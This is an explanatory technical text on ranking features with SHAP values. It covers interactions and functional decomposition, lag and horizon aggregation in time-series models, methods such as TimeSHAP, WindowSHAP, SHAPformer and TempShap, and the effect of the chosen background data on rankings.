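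Mean absolute SHAP combines how strong a feature's effect is with how common it is. A feature that adds 0.05 to everyone's prediction has the same mean absolute SHAP as one that adds 5 for one person in a hundred and nothing for the rest, but a doctor would treat the two very differently.

The order of the rows in a *beeswarm plot* still depends on a summary. According to SHAP's documentation, the default, mean absolute SHAP, favours broad effects over rare, strong ones, but users can sort by the largest absolute value instead. In the Bank of England's inflation model, the supply-chain index would probably have a long tail too, but because the plot has no time axis, it would not show that most of that tail came from two consecutive years.

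### Showing developers four rankings

In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) examined whether model developers would benefit from seeing several rankings. They interviewed ten developers in the summer of 2020, all of whom used the mean absolute ranking somewhere in their work. Some already knew that it could undervalue features that rarely matter but have a large influence when they do.

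The researchers then compared four rankings: by mean absolute SHAP, by range, by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and by how often a feature was among the top three. They used two models. One, trained on the Adult dataset from the 1994 US census, predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The other predicted the risk of death using data from the NHANES health survey, the source of Lundberg and colleagues' mortality data.

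In the Adult model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain and weekly working hours differed in a similar way:

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Share of people for whom it is in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gain | 0.73 | 20% |
| Hours worked per week | 0.43 | 34% |

Capital gain had the higher average but strongly affected the predictions for fewer people. In the NHANES model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count ranked high on the percentile range. Its strong effects were therefore more widespread, while the red cell count's may have come from a few outliers.

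Seven of the ten developers returned for a second interview of about an hour. Each first saw the standard ranking with a beeswarm plot and plots of individual features, then all four rankings. For each set, they described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-specialist, and what they would check next.

Five of the seven developers looked for places where the rankings disagreed. One used the disagreement over capital gain to trace that feature's high average to outliers. Another, while following up the top-three ranking, found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which was probably a missing or mistyped value. Three developers, including two of those five, looked for features that were high in every ranking and trusted those more.

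The extra rankings also made the developers less certain. One said the rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is". Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this because they thought the standard chart encouraged too much confidence. The developers most often complained that comparing four rankings would take too long in everyday work.

The study was small, and all the participants were experienced. Everyone saw the standard ranking first, so some of the added doubt may have come from seeing more charts. The interviews did not test whether the less certain answers were more accurate. The clearest benefit was that disagreements between rankings helped developers find suspicious data.

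### Adding direction, uncertainty and fit

More recent studies still use mean absolute SHAP but report other measures alongside it. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied reward models, which score chatbot answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They trained a second model to predict how well a reward model would judge a pair of answers, and used SHAP to find which groups of features contributed most to that prediction.

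Besides the mean absolute value, they report a harmonic mean rank. They rank the groups by the size of their contributions for each pair of answers, then average the reciprocals of each group's ranks across all pairs and invert the result. In the ten-week example, A would score 1.05, C 2.07 and B 2.5, where lower is better. Unlike a count of first places, this score takes into account that C came second in nine weeks. They also report the correlation between a feature's values and its SHAP values, which indicates the direction of the feature's effect.

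One of their results shows that a high average can come mostly from one group. In one dataset, information about the users had the second-highest mean absolute SHAP for predicting how much better the reward model did on pairs from its training data. Most of that value came from users with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom the dataset's creators had recruited in a separate wave.

In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) proposed a fuller replacement for the bar chart. Their method selects the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP and fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from them, with all variables standardised. The table lists each feature's SHAP score, regression coefficient and confidence interval. For the regression as a whole, fidelity is the share of the variation in the model's output that it reproduces, and stability measures how little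 its coefficients change when the researchers resample the data.

The coefficient is included to show direction, which an importance score does not show. In the model f = a(x1² − 1) + c·x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and standardised and x1 is symmetric around zero, the SHAP values are a(x1² − 1) and c·x2. If a is large enough, x1 ranks first, but its regression coefficient is zero because the output rises equally on both sides of zero. Electricity demand can depend on temperature in this way, peaking in both cold and hot weather.

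Kim and colleagues first tested the table on artificial data where they knew each feature's role. The rank correlation between SHAP importance and the size of the coefficient was only 0.46, and about 56% of the selected features had no clear direction. The regression always gave the right sign to features with a truly linear effect, and gave a strong direction to features without one about 7% of the time.

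They then applied it to random forests, which average many decision trees, on seven real datasets. Three of them show how the measures can diverge:

| Dataset | Selected features with a clear direction | Fidelity | Average change in coefficients under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Cycle Power Plant | 100% | 0.98 | 1% |
| Bike Sharing | 64% | 0.40 | 13% |
| California Housing | 88% | 0.78 | 65% |

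For the power plant, a list of features with plus and minus signs summarizes the model well. For bike sharing, the coefficients are fairly stable but miss most of the model's behavior. For California housing, the regression fits reasonably well, but another sample could give very different coefficients. In a separate test with artificial outcomes, the nominal confidence intervals for California housing contained the correct coefficient only about 75% of the time, compared with at least 97% for the other six datasets.

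These experiments test the table's statistics but not whether the table helps people understand models better. The intervals are calculated as if the selected features were fixed in advance and the rows were independent, so they are likely too narrow for data in date order. Because features are still chosen by mean absolute SHAP, a top-five table for the Adult model would leave out capital loss.

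## Interactions between features

A model contains an **interaction** when part of its output depends on two or more features jointly. At the kiosk, for example, a price rise might lose more sales on a hot day than on a cold one. SHAP gives each feature a single contribution per date, so it divides the joint part between temperature and price. A feature's contribution can therefore change while its own value stays the same, and separate effects of one feature can cancel within that contribution before the analyst takes absolute values.

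### How SHAP divides a joint effect

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, explain the division by first splitting the prediction into parts. They use the same v(S) as interventional SHAP, the average output when only the features in S have their actual values. With two features, the parts are

base value = v(∅)

main effect of feature 1 = v({1}) − v(∅)

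main effect of feature 2 = v({2}) − v(∅)

interaction = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

A **main effect** is what a feature adds on its own, and the interaction is what a pair adds beyond its two main effects. In the company example, Ana's main effect is 10, Ben's is 20, and their interaction is 20. With more features, a group's part is v of the group minus the base value and the parts of all smaller groups inside it. The parts add up to the prediction. Statisticians call this breakdown a functional decomposition.

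A SHAP value takes an equal share of every part that involves its feature:

φ(j) = main effect of j + 1/2 of each interaction with one other feature + 1/3 of each interaction with two others + …

Ana therefore gets 10 + 20/2 = 20, as before. The formula follows from the proof outlined in the first section because the parts are the weights of the simple games.

Hiabu and colleagues illustrate the consequences with the function f = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2. Suppose that x1 and x2 are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The base value is then 0, the main effects are x1 and x2, and the interaction is 2·x1·x2. Each feature gets half of the interaction, so φ1 = x1 + x1·x2. There are four equally likely cases:

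| x1 | x2 | Prediction | Main effect of x1 | x1's half of the interaction | φ1 | φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| +1 | −1 | −2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

### Contributions that move while their input stands still

Suppose the first two rows are consecutive dates. x1 stays at +1, x2 falls from +1 to −1, and the prediction falls by 6. x2's contribution falls by 4 and x1's by 2, so a chart of contributions over time attributes a third of the drop to x1, which didn't change. The direct method of Budhathoki and colleagues would attribute the whole drop to x2.

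The functional decomposition also avoids the problem. The main effect of x1 stays at +1, the main effect of x2 falls by 2, and the interaction falls by 4. In general, changing a feature's value can change only the parts that involve that feature, because each part depends only on the values of its own features.

In a model of bicycle rentals, Hiabu and colleagues found that whether a day was a working day had no main effect on the prediction but interacted strongly with the hour. Working days had more rentals in the morning and fewer around noon and at night. The contribution of "working day" must therefore rise and fall over the course of a Monday, even though the input's value stays the same. The model also had a three-way interaction, in which the joint effect of hour and temperature was stronger on days off.

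### Effects that cancel inside one feature

When x1 is +1 and x2 is −1, the SHAP value of x1 is zero, the sum of a main effect of +1 and an interaction share of −1. But x1 still matters there, because switching it to −1 would raise the prediction from −2 to 0. Hiabu and colleagues call such a value "quite misleading". They note that plotting x1's SHAP values for all instances would reveal its effect but would not correct the value for this instance.

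The cancellation also affects the ranking. Over the four cases, the mean absolute SHAP value of x1 is (2 + 0 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 1. Its main effect and its share of the interaction each have an average size of 1, but they have opposite signs in half the cases and cancel.

Now add an independent feature x3, also +1 or −1, with the term 1.5·x3. Its contribution is always +1.5 or −1.5, so it leads the usual ranking by 1.5 to 1. Hiabu and colleagues propose an alternative score that takes absolute values before adding the parts:

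score of j = average |main effect of j| + 1/2 · average |each interaction with one other feature| + 1/3 · average |each interaction with two others| + …

On this score, x1 gets 1 + 1 = 2 and ranks above x3, which still gets 1.5. The score is never lower than mean absolute SHAP, and the two are equal if a feature's parts never have opposite signs.

One argument for the alternative is that the output really is more sensitive to x1. Switching x1 between −1 and +1 changes the prediction by 6 when x2 is +1 and by 2 when x2 is −1, which averages 4. Switching x3 always changes it by 3. However, Hiabu and colleagues acknowledge that their score lacks the kind of theoretical justification that additive importance measures have. It is probably best used as a check. A large gap between it and mean absolute SHAP indicates that a feature has opposing effects that the usual ranking hides. (Contributions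 from several lags of one variable can cancel in a similar way.)

The root mean square only partly solves the problem. For x1 it is √2 (about 1.41), which is closer to x3's 1.5 but still below it.

### SHAP interaction values

For tree models, analysts more often use SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues base on an interaction index from game theory. These separate interactions between pairs of features but not those between larger groups. For features i and j, the value is

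Φ(i,j) = 1/2 · Σ q(S) · ( v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ), with q(S) = |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)!

The sum runs over every group S that contains neither feature. The expression in the large brackets is how much more i adds to the group when j is already present. The weights q(S) sum to 1, so the formula averages this difference over all groups. The factor 1/2 splits the result equally between Φ(i,j) and Φ(j,i).

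The main effect is whatever remains of the SHAP value:

Φ(i,i) = φ(i) − sum of Φ(i,j) over all other features j

Each prediction now has a square table of contributions instead of a row, and the entries sum to the prediction minus the base value. In the example with x1 and x2, Φ(1,2) = x1·x2 and Φ(1,1) = x1, as in the functional decomposition.

The two methods differ when three or more features interact. Take f = x1·x2·x3, again with independent inputs of +1 or −1, at the point (1, 1, 1). The functional decomposition contains only a three-way interaction of 1. SHAP interaction values cover only single features and pairs, so they give each pair a total interaction of 1/2, which adds up to 1.5, and each feature a "main effect" of −1/6 to bring the sum back to 1. No feature has an effect on its own in this model, so a small main effect among SHAP interaction values may be a remainder from interactions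 among three or more features.

### Blood pressure, sex and age

Lundberg and colleagues applied interaction values to the mortality model from the previous section. They first plotted each person's systolic blood pressure against its SHAP value. A reading of 180 mmHg added between 0.2 and 0.6 to the logarithm of the risk, which multiplies the risk by about 1.2 to 1.8, depending on the person. Without interactions, everyone with the same reading would have the same SHAP value.

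Colouring the dots by age showed that age explained most of this spread. High blood pressure raised the model's predicted risk more in younger people than in older ones. To confirm this, the researchers used interaction values to split each SHAP value into the interaction with age and everything else. Removing the interaction with age removed most of the spread.

In the second example, sex interacts with age. Being male always raised the predicted risk, so ordinary SHAP values were higher for men than for women throughout and did not clearly show how the gap changed with age. The interaction values showed that the gap was largest at age 60. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that men's higher risk of dying from cardiovascular disease around that age may explain this.

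These values come from the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, which can distort interactions. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) compared a path-dependent method with one that uses the background data directly. In a model of the Adult income data, the direct method showed that being of prime working age slightly raised predicted income for husbands but had a near-zero or slightly negative effect for wives. The path-dependent method did not show this difference. In 33 of 96 datasets, it misstated the importance of at least one leading part by more than 30%.

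### The cost of reporting interactions separately

The first drawback of measuring interactions is the number of results. The 54 indicators in the Bank of England's inflation model form 1,431 pairs, before counting larger groups or lags. A full decomposition of ten features can have 1,023 parts besides the base value. Tree models usually have far fewer, because features can interact only if they appear together on a path from the root of a tree to a leaf. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping only main effects and pairs if larger interactions are negligible, and reporting how much the simplified model's predictions differ from the original model's.

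Computing time used to be a serious obstacle as well. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that, for their kidney disease data with 333 features, a method that works with any model would take almost two days of processor time to compute SHAP values and over three years to compute interaction values. Recent algorithms have reduced this time considerably.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) gives a faster way to compute path-dependent interaction values. A Shapley interaction is an average over different probabilities of the other features being present. In a tree, the quantity to average is a polynomial in that probability, and evaluating it at eight fixed points gives a result as precise as the computer's number format allows. On a CPU, this method computed pairwise values 3.8 to 58 times faster than TreeSHAP, and the code has been merged into XGBoost. For a model of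 the Adult data with 1,000 trees, the time for 100 people fell from 32.5 to 2.4 seconds. The pairwise values still take about 18 times as long per person as ordinary SHAP values computed with the same method.

Interventional values require a different algorithm. According to *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), the SHAP library doesn't support interaction values with background data, but Liu and colleagues' method, FastPD, does. For each leaf, FastPD records how many background rows would reach it if the tree ignored its splits on a given group of features. It reuses these counts for every prediction, so running time grows in proportion to the number of rows instead of its square. With 8,000 rows and 20 small trees, FastPD took 1.26 seconds to produce everything needed for the full decomposition, while the SHAP library took 295 seconds for ordinary interventional SHAP values alone.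 FastPD works best with shallow trees because its memory use grows quickly with depth.

For other kinds of model, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which trains a tree model to predict v(S) from a sample of feature groups and then calculates the tree model's interactions exactly. In tests on 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the leading alternatives, and it worked with more than 1,000 features. A further step corrects for differences between the tree model and the original. The correction improves estimates for pairs when there are fewer than about 30 features, but it can make estimates worse for larger groups because sampling noise grows rapidly with group size.

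### Which ranking to use

Even with a faster algorithm, one must still choose how much of an interaction to count towards each feature. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three options: leave interactions out, split them equally among the features involved, as Shapley values do, or count them in full for each of those features. It applies all three to single predictions and to the variance of the model's output.

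In the example with x3, the variance is 1 for each of the main effects of x1 and x2, 4 for their interaction and 2.25 for x3. The options then give:

| Measure | x1 | x3 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 1 | 1.5 | x3 |
| Absolute parts added separately | 2 | 1.5 | x1 |
| Variance, without interactions | 1 | 2.25 | x3 |
| Variance, interactions split equally | 3 | 2.25 | x1 |
| Variance, interactions counted in full | 5 | 2.25 | x1 |

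Only splitting the interaction's variance equally makes the three features' shares add up to the total variance of 8.25. Leaving interactions out gives 4.25, and counting them in full gives 12.25 because the interaction is counted twice. The interaction can also be ranked separately. By average size, it would come first with 2, followed by x3 with 1.5 and the main effects of x1 and x2 with 1 each.

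The choice can also matter with real data. In a model of California house prices, Fumagalli and colleagues found that median income by itself had almost no effect on the variance, but had a strong effect when they counted its interactions in full, particularly those with latitude and longitude. A chart of its main effect alone would wrongly suggest that income hardly matters to this model.

The size and sign of an interaction do not fully describe it. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives two examples with inputs that are high half the time. In the first, the model returns 1 if either input is high, and both inputs are high. In the second, the model returns 1 only if both inputs are high, and x1 is high but x2 is low. In both examples, the interaction is −0.25 and the SHAP value of x1 is 0.125. Once x2 is known, x1 adds nothing in either example, because x2 is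 already enough for an output of 1 in the first and prevents it in the second.

To distinguish such cases, Oh's method compares a feature's effect on its own with its effect when the other features have their actual values. It also checks whether those other features can produce the same effect without it, then labels the feature's role, for example as amplified, redundant, blocked or reversed. In random forests trained on four real datasets, 45% to 57% of pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels. This comparison covered only features with a noticeable effect and a reliable label, about a quarter of the total. In tests with known answers, the method correctly identified redundant and blocked features about three quarters of the time.

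## Lags, input windows and forecast horizons

Forecasting models often use past values of a variable as well as its latest one. Their contributions then involve two kinds of time. One is the date of the prediction, which orders a contribution series. The other is the **lag**, which is how far back an input lies from that date. The stretch of history that the model reads for one prediction is its **input window**. (This is different from the window over which an analyst averages contributions.)

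Suppose a second kiosk model predicts sales from past sales alone, as 192 + 0.5 × the previous day's sales + 0.3 × sales a week earlier. Sales and predictions both average 960 cones. If the kiosk sells 1,060 cones on 1 July, the extra 100 add 50 cones to the forecast for 2 July and 30 to the forecast for 8 July. The same observation contributes to both forecasts, at a lag of one day in the first and seven days in the second.

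Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, proved that the linear formula from the first section also holds for autoregressive models, which predict a series from a weighted sum of its own past values. Each lag counts as a separate feature. The paper also gives formulas for models that use past forecast errors, but these are less well supported because the proof equates each error with the change from one observation to the next, which is true only if every forecast equalled the previous value.

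They also suggest adding up an observation's contributions to all the forecasts that used it, which gives 50 + 30 = 80 cones for 1 July. A spike in this total marks an event that affected several forecasts. In a model of one household's electricity use, they could trace most jumps to a single group of appliances.

Many models also predict several steps ahead at once, and each step, or **horizon**, has its own contributions. The table for a single date then has three dimensions: variable, lag and horizon. An electricity model described below uses 2,184 input values to predict 168 hours, which gives 366,912 possible contributions per forecast. A global ranking has to reduce all of these to one number per variable.

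### Adding lags before or after taking absolute values

An analyst can add a variable's lags first and then ignore the sign, or ignore the signs first and then add. With L lags, this gives two scores:

net score = average over dates of | φ(1,t) + … + φ(L,t) |

gross score = average over dates of ( |φ(1,t)| + … + |φ(L,t)| )

Suppose three variables make the same contributions on every date:

| Variable | Contributions | Largest single lag | Net score | Gross score |
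|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 and −1 at two lags | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | +0.1 at each of twelve lags | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C | +0.5 at one lag | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B ranks last when lags are ranked separately, although its twelve lags together contribute more than twice as much as C. A ranks first by gross score and last by net score.

The contributions of a variable's lags can cancel when a model responds to changes. Suppose the output includes yesterday's value of a variable minus the value from the day before. If the variable stays one unit above its average, the two lags contribute +1 and −1. The net score, which adds them with their signs, is zero, correctly reflecting that a steady high level does not affect this forecast. The gross score, which adds their absolute values, is 2, because the model uses both values and would react if only one of them changed. The net score is therefore better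 for measuring how a variable affected the forecasts, and the gross score is better for finding which parts of its history the model uses.

Averaging over lags instead of summing over them would reduce B's score to 0.1. Averaging does not change the ranking if every variable has the same number of lags, but otherwise it penalises variables with more lags.

The same problem arises across forecast horizons. In an electricity forecast, the hour of day lowers nighttime predictions and raises daytime ones. Summing these signed contributions gives the feature's net effect on the total for the full day, and this effect may be close to zero. Averaging their absolute values shows how strongly the hour shapes the daily curve.

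### One player or many

Adding up a variable's lag contributions can also give a different result from treating its whole history as one player in the Shapley calculation. In *ShaTS*, Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) reviewed research on industrial fault and attack detection and found that several studies calculate SHAP values for each moment and then add them up by sensor. Their method groups the inputs before calculating Shapley values, so a player can be one sensor over the whole input window, all sensors at one moment, or all sensors in one part of the plant.

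A variable's total SHAP contribution can depend on whether its lags are treated as separate players or as one. Suppose the model is f = a1 · a2 · b, where a1 and a2 are two lags of the same variable, a. All three inputs are 1, and the reference value for each is 0. The output is 1 only if all three inputs are present, so as separate players they get 1/3 each, and the two lags of a add up to 2/3. If the two lags are treated as one player, a and b get 1/2 each.

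Summing the SHAP values of a variable's lags gives the variable a share of each interaction that depends on how many of its lags take part, while treating the lags as a single feature splits the interaction equally among the variables involved. The two methods agree when no interaction combines several lags of one variable with another variable, as in a linear model.

Owen values, a 1977 extension of Shapley's rule, first divide the output among whole variables, then divide each variable's share among its lags. In the example, b gets 1/2 and the two lags of a get 1/4 each.

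Villani and colleagues propose another method whose lag contributions add up to the value for the whole variable. It calculates each variable's Shapley value with its whole history as one player, then repeats the calculation with the oldest observations always present. The drop in a variable's value is the contribution of its oldest observation, and the method repeats this step for each later observation in the input window. With seven variables and ten lags, it needs 10 × 2⁷ = 1,280 combinations instead of 2⁷⁰. However, it goes through the lags only from oldest to newest, so if two lags of a variable have an effect only together, it attributes the whole effect to the more recent one.

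### TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one event at a time and carries information forward from earlier events. If an analyst applies SHAP only to the latest event, that event gets all the credit. To avoid this, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, explain the prediction by replacing inputs throughout the sequence with their training averages. They choose the players in three ways:

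- To score features, each player is one feature over the whole sequence.
- To score events, each player is one event with all its features.
- To score single cells (one feature at one event), the cells where the highest-scoring features and events meet are separate players, and the method groups the remaining cells.

Long sequences have too many events for this, so TimeSHAP first shortens them. It splits the sequence into an older and a newer part and treats them as two players. It then moves the split back in time until the older part contributes less than a chosen threshold, and treats that part as a single player. The test uses the older part's net contribution, so it could miss old events with large effects that cancel out.

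Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to a bank's model for detecting stolen accounts. A threshold of 0.025 reduced the median sequence from about 139 events to 14. On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score and earlier events for the rest. In one case with a score of 0.84, the latest transaction contributed only 0.001, while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. That change began a typical fraud pattern of a settings change, a login and then a transaction.

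In *WindowSHAP* (2023), Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues argued that the important moments in a sequence need not be recent. Their method also explains the prediction, but it assigns SHAP values to blocks of time within each variable. It has three versions. The stationary version uses blocks of equal length. The sliding version moves one block along the sequence and compares it with everything outside it. The dynamic version starts with one block per variable and repeatedly halves every block whose SHAP value is above a threshold, until no block exceeds the threshold or the number of blocks reaches a maximum.

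For a model of brain-injury patients with 62 variables over 120 hours, grouping the hours into blocks of ten cut computing time by 80%. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) suggests using such blocks to see whether a forecast of sovereign default reflects a year of gradual deterioration or a shock in the last week.

Positive and negative effects can cancel within a block. Nayebi and colleagues consider this an advantage because it removes scattered values that mean little. That is reasonable for noise, but not for a model that responds to a rise from the first half of a block to the second. If the two halves contribute −0.5 and +0.5, the dynamic version computes a total of zero and never splits the block.

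### SHAPformer: days of history as players

*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) presents SHAPformer, a forecasting model that can run with some of its inputs missing. SHAPformer is a Transformer, a neural network in which attention weights control how much each part of the input affects the result. Setting an input's weights to zero removes it, so the method needs no background data. During training, each group of inputs is left out half the time so that the model learns to predict without it.

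The main test used hourly electricity demand in south-west Germany from 2015 to 2019. SHAPformer predicts the next 168 hours from the past week's demand and six other variables: hour, weekday, month, holidays, temperature and precipitation. These other variables cover both weeks, so the model has perfect weather forecasts. Each past day of demand and each of the other variables is a player. The thirteen players form 8,192 combinations, few enough to evaluate them all. The 2025 version uses Owen values, which first assign past demand a single share alongside the other variables, then split that share among the seven days. The values explain the prediction and can be calculated without the actual outcome.

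A later version of the paper (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) added German electricity prices and more comparisons. On the demand data, SHAPformer's typical error was 265.9 megawatts, compared with 263.1 for a standard Transformer, 387.0 for XGBoost and 652.3 for repeating the previous week. On the price data, SHAPformer had the lowest error of all the models.

To test the explanations, the researchers also generated artificial data and calculated SHAP values for the process that produced them. They then compared SHAPformer with three ways of explaining a standard Transformer. One of these, PermutationSHAP, adds inputs in a few random orders and averages their effects. The table gives errors and variation in percentage points of each feature's share of total importance:

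| Method | Seconds per explanation (demand data) | Error in importance (artificial data) | Variation between training runs (demand data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 136.65 | 11.09 | 0.50 |
| PermutationSHAP | 484.34 | 7.98 | 0.75 |
| WindowSHAP variant | 3.54 | 5.41 | 0.40 |
| SHAPformer | 0.60 | 1.64 | 1.60 |

SHAPformer was the fastest and most accurate on these measures, but its rankings varied more between training runs. It also took two to thirteen times as long to train as the other neural networks.

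The accuracy comparison probably gives SHAPformer an advantage. The correct values in the test reflect the dependencies between inputs, as conditional SHAP does. SHAPformer comes close to conditional SHAP because it learns to make the best prediction from whatever inputs are present. The other methods fill in missing inputs largely independently, and they explain a different model, which may have learned other patterns. Their larger errors therefore don't necessarily mean that they explain that model badly.

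The two models' input rankings also differed on the real demand data, despite similar accuracy. SHAPformer's most important input was past demand, followed by weekday and hour. For the standard Transformer, PermutationSHAP and WindowSHAP gave much more importance to the hour and weekday than to past demand. Since past demand also reveals the daily and weekly pattern, a model can get that pattern from either source.

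These rankings ignore the sign of the SHAP values, but two forecasts from December 2019 show when the variables raised or lowered the predictions. In the forecast starting on 1 December, cold weather raised the predictions for the first days, and milder weather lowered them for the last two days. Past demand raised the predictions for weekdays. In the forecast starting on 17 December, temperature raised the predictions throughout, while past demand lowered them from the third day on, mainly because demand had been lower on the last two days of the input window.

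The study's global plots of SHAP values against feature values show only the prediction for 24 hours ahead, one of 168 horizons.

### TempShap: every lag as a player

Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, make every combination of variable and lag a separate player. Their method explains the loss, here the squared error, instead of the prediction. A positive value means that an input reduced the error, so the calculation requires the actual outcome. (A later section compares the two kinds of explanation.)

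For each forecast, TempShap works as follows:

1. It replaces all the inputs with their training averages.
2. It restores them one at a time in a random order and records how much each one changes the squared error at every horizon.
3. It repeats this in the reverse order and averages the two results.
4. It averages over more pairs of orders to improve the estimate.

For a linear model, a single pair gives the exact answer. The squared error then contains only effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs, and each member of a pair comes second in exactly one of the two orders. If q is an input's contribution to the prediction, the formula simplifies to

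contribution to the reduction in loss = q · (error with all inputs at their averages + actual error)

Within one forecast at one horizon, the two kinds of contribution are therefore proportional, and both give the same picture of which lags matter.

Zhao and colleagues average the absolute values over forecasts and horizons to get a profile by lag, and over forecasts and lags to get a profile by horizon. The gross score above also takes absolute values before averaging.

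The first test of TempShap used artificial data with a 24-step input window, numbered from 0 at the oldest step. One feature mattered only around position 9 and another only around position 17. TempShap estimated the centres of these periods at 9.4 and 16.4. PAX-TS, which changes small parts of the input without forming groups of players, estimated them at 9.4 and 15.2. A Shapley method with whole features as players identified the right two features but couldn't show when they mattered.

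The choice of players made a large difference in another test, where two features were nearly identical noisy copies of the signal that determined the outcome. The researchers compared the credit each method gave the pair with the increase in error from removing both. TempShap's values added up to 104% of the increase. Removing one input at a time gave only 50%, because the other copy could replace it. Exact Shapley values with each whole feature as one player gave 347%, which is possible because they only have to add up to the right total across all features, not for each pair. Removing one copy's entire history while keeping the other also creates inputs that are very unlike the training data.

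The main experiments used three real datasets: 14 weather variables from Jena in Germany, seven measurements from an electrical transformer (ETTh1), and eight exchange rates. The models predicted temperature, oil temperature and the Australian exchange rate, each from 24 past steps to 24 future ones. The researchers compared an LSTM (a recurrent network), a Transformer and a linear model called DLinear:

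| Data and model | Leading feature | Centre of lag profile (0 = oldest, 23 = latest) | Step at which the ranking settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jena, LSTM | Potential temperature | 12.5 | 16 |
| Jena, Transformer | Potential temperature | 11.9 | 17 |
| Jena, DLinear | Air density | 11.4 | 2 |
| ETTh1, LSTM | Oil temperature | 12.6 | 5 |
| ETTh1, Transformer | Oil temperature | 13.0 | 1 |
| ETTh1, DLinear | Oil temperature | 12.2 | 1 |
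| Exchange rates, LSTM | Australian rate | 14.3 | 1 |
| Exchange rates, Transformer | Australian rate | 11.5 | 4 |
| Exchange rates, DLinear | Australian rate | 11.5 | 4 |

The last column compares the ranking for all horizons up to a given step with the ranking for the full 24 steps, and gives the first step from which their rank correlation stays at 0.9 or higher. For the Jena LSTM and Transformer, that step comes about two thirds of the way through the forecast. A single ranking for the whole day could therefore mislead someone who uses these models only for the next few hours. The leading feature's importance also rises and falls across the horizon instead of steadily declining.

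Most of the lag profiles are nearly flat, so their centres are close to 11.5, the middle of the input window. The centre alone can't distinguish a flat profile from one with peaks at both ends, so the full profile is more informative. Recent inputs don't always matter most, but in an example from *CNN-transformer-based model explained by SHAP and multi-head attention weights*, the ten most recent lags accounted for about 85% of the total size of the SHAP values.

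Each row's results come from a single trained model, and some are uncertain. Repeated estimates of the lag profile for the exchange-rate Transformer differed noticeably. Filling in missing inputs according to their correlations moved the centre of the lag profile by three steps for the exchange-rate LSTM and by at most one step for the others. Explaining the prediction instead of the loss moved the centres by at most 0.3 steps and changed the leading feature in only one of the nine cases.

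Zhao and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked inputs first and measured how quickly the forecasts got worse. They ranked the inputs by signed value, so those that had reduced the error went first. With training averages as replacements, TempShap's ranking did better than removing one input at a time in 26 of 27 runs, and better than PAX-TS in 24. With replacements predicted from the remaining inputs, it did better in only 11 and 3 runs, respectively. In that test, ranking the inputs by mean absolute TempShap value gave the best median result.

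## How the reference data, the window and refitting change the result

Before ranking features, an analyst has to choose the background data, the dates to average over, and whether to explain one model or a series of refitted ones. Changing the background data or the dates can reorder the features even when the forecasts stay the same.

### Changing the background

The contributions in the ten-week table measure distances from a background outside those weeks. Because the model is additive, using the ten weeks themselves as the background simply moves each feature's zero point to its own average for the period:

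| Feature | Old average | New contributions | Old mean absolute SHAP | New mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 and −1, as before | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | +0.8 | +7.2 in week 7, −0.8 in the others | 0.8 | 1.44 |
| C | +0.9 | 0 in every week | 0.9 | 0 |

B now ranks first and C last. The predictions stay the same because the base value rises by 1.7, the sum of the three old averages. The standard deviations are still 1.0, 2.4 and 0, because in an additive model they don't depend on the background. This makes them a useful check when there is no obvious reference.

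*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes SHAP values as contrasts between an input and a set of reference inputs. In its example, a moving company's model recommends only applicants who are both male and good at lifting. In the background data, 90% of applicants are male and 50% are good lifters. For a man who lifts well, the model returns 1. KernelSHAP, which here computes interventional SHAP values, gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting, although the model treats the two features identically. (Conditional SHAP gives 0.028 and 0.472.) Being male gets little credit because most other applicants are male too. Similarly, a condition that held in nearly every background month will get little credit for a forecast that depends on it.

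If every combination of the two features is equally common in the background, each feature gets 0.375. But that background includes women who are good lifters, and the original data contain none. Merrick and Taly warn that references full of unusual inputs can hide relevant behaviour.

Trying several backgrounds need not take much computation. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that the SHAP values for a whole background are the average of the values calculated against each of its rows separately. An analyst can therefore calculate the contributions against every past month once, then average them over calm months, recessions or any other group of months.

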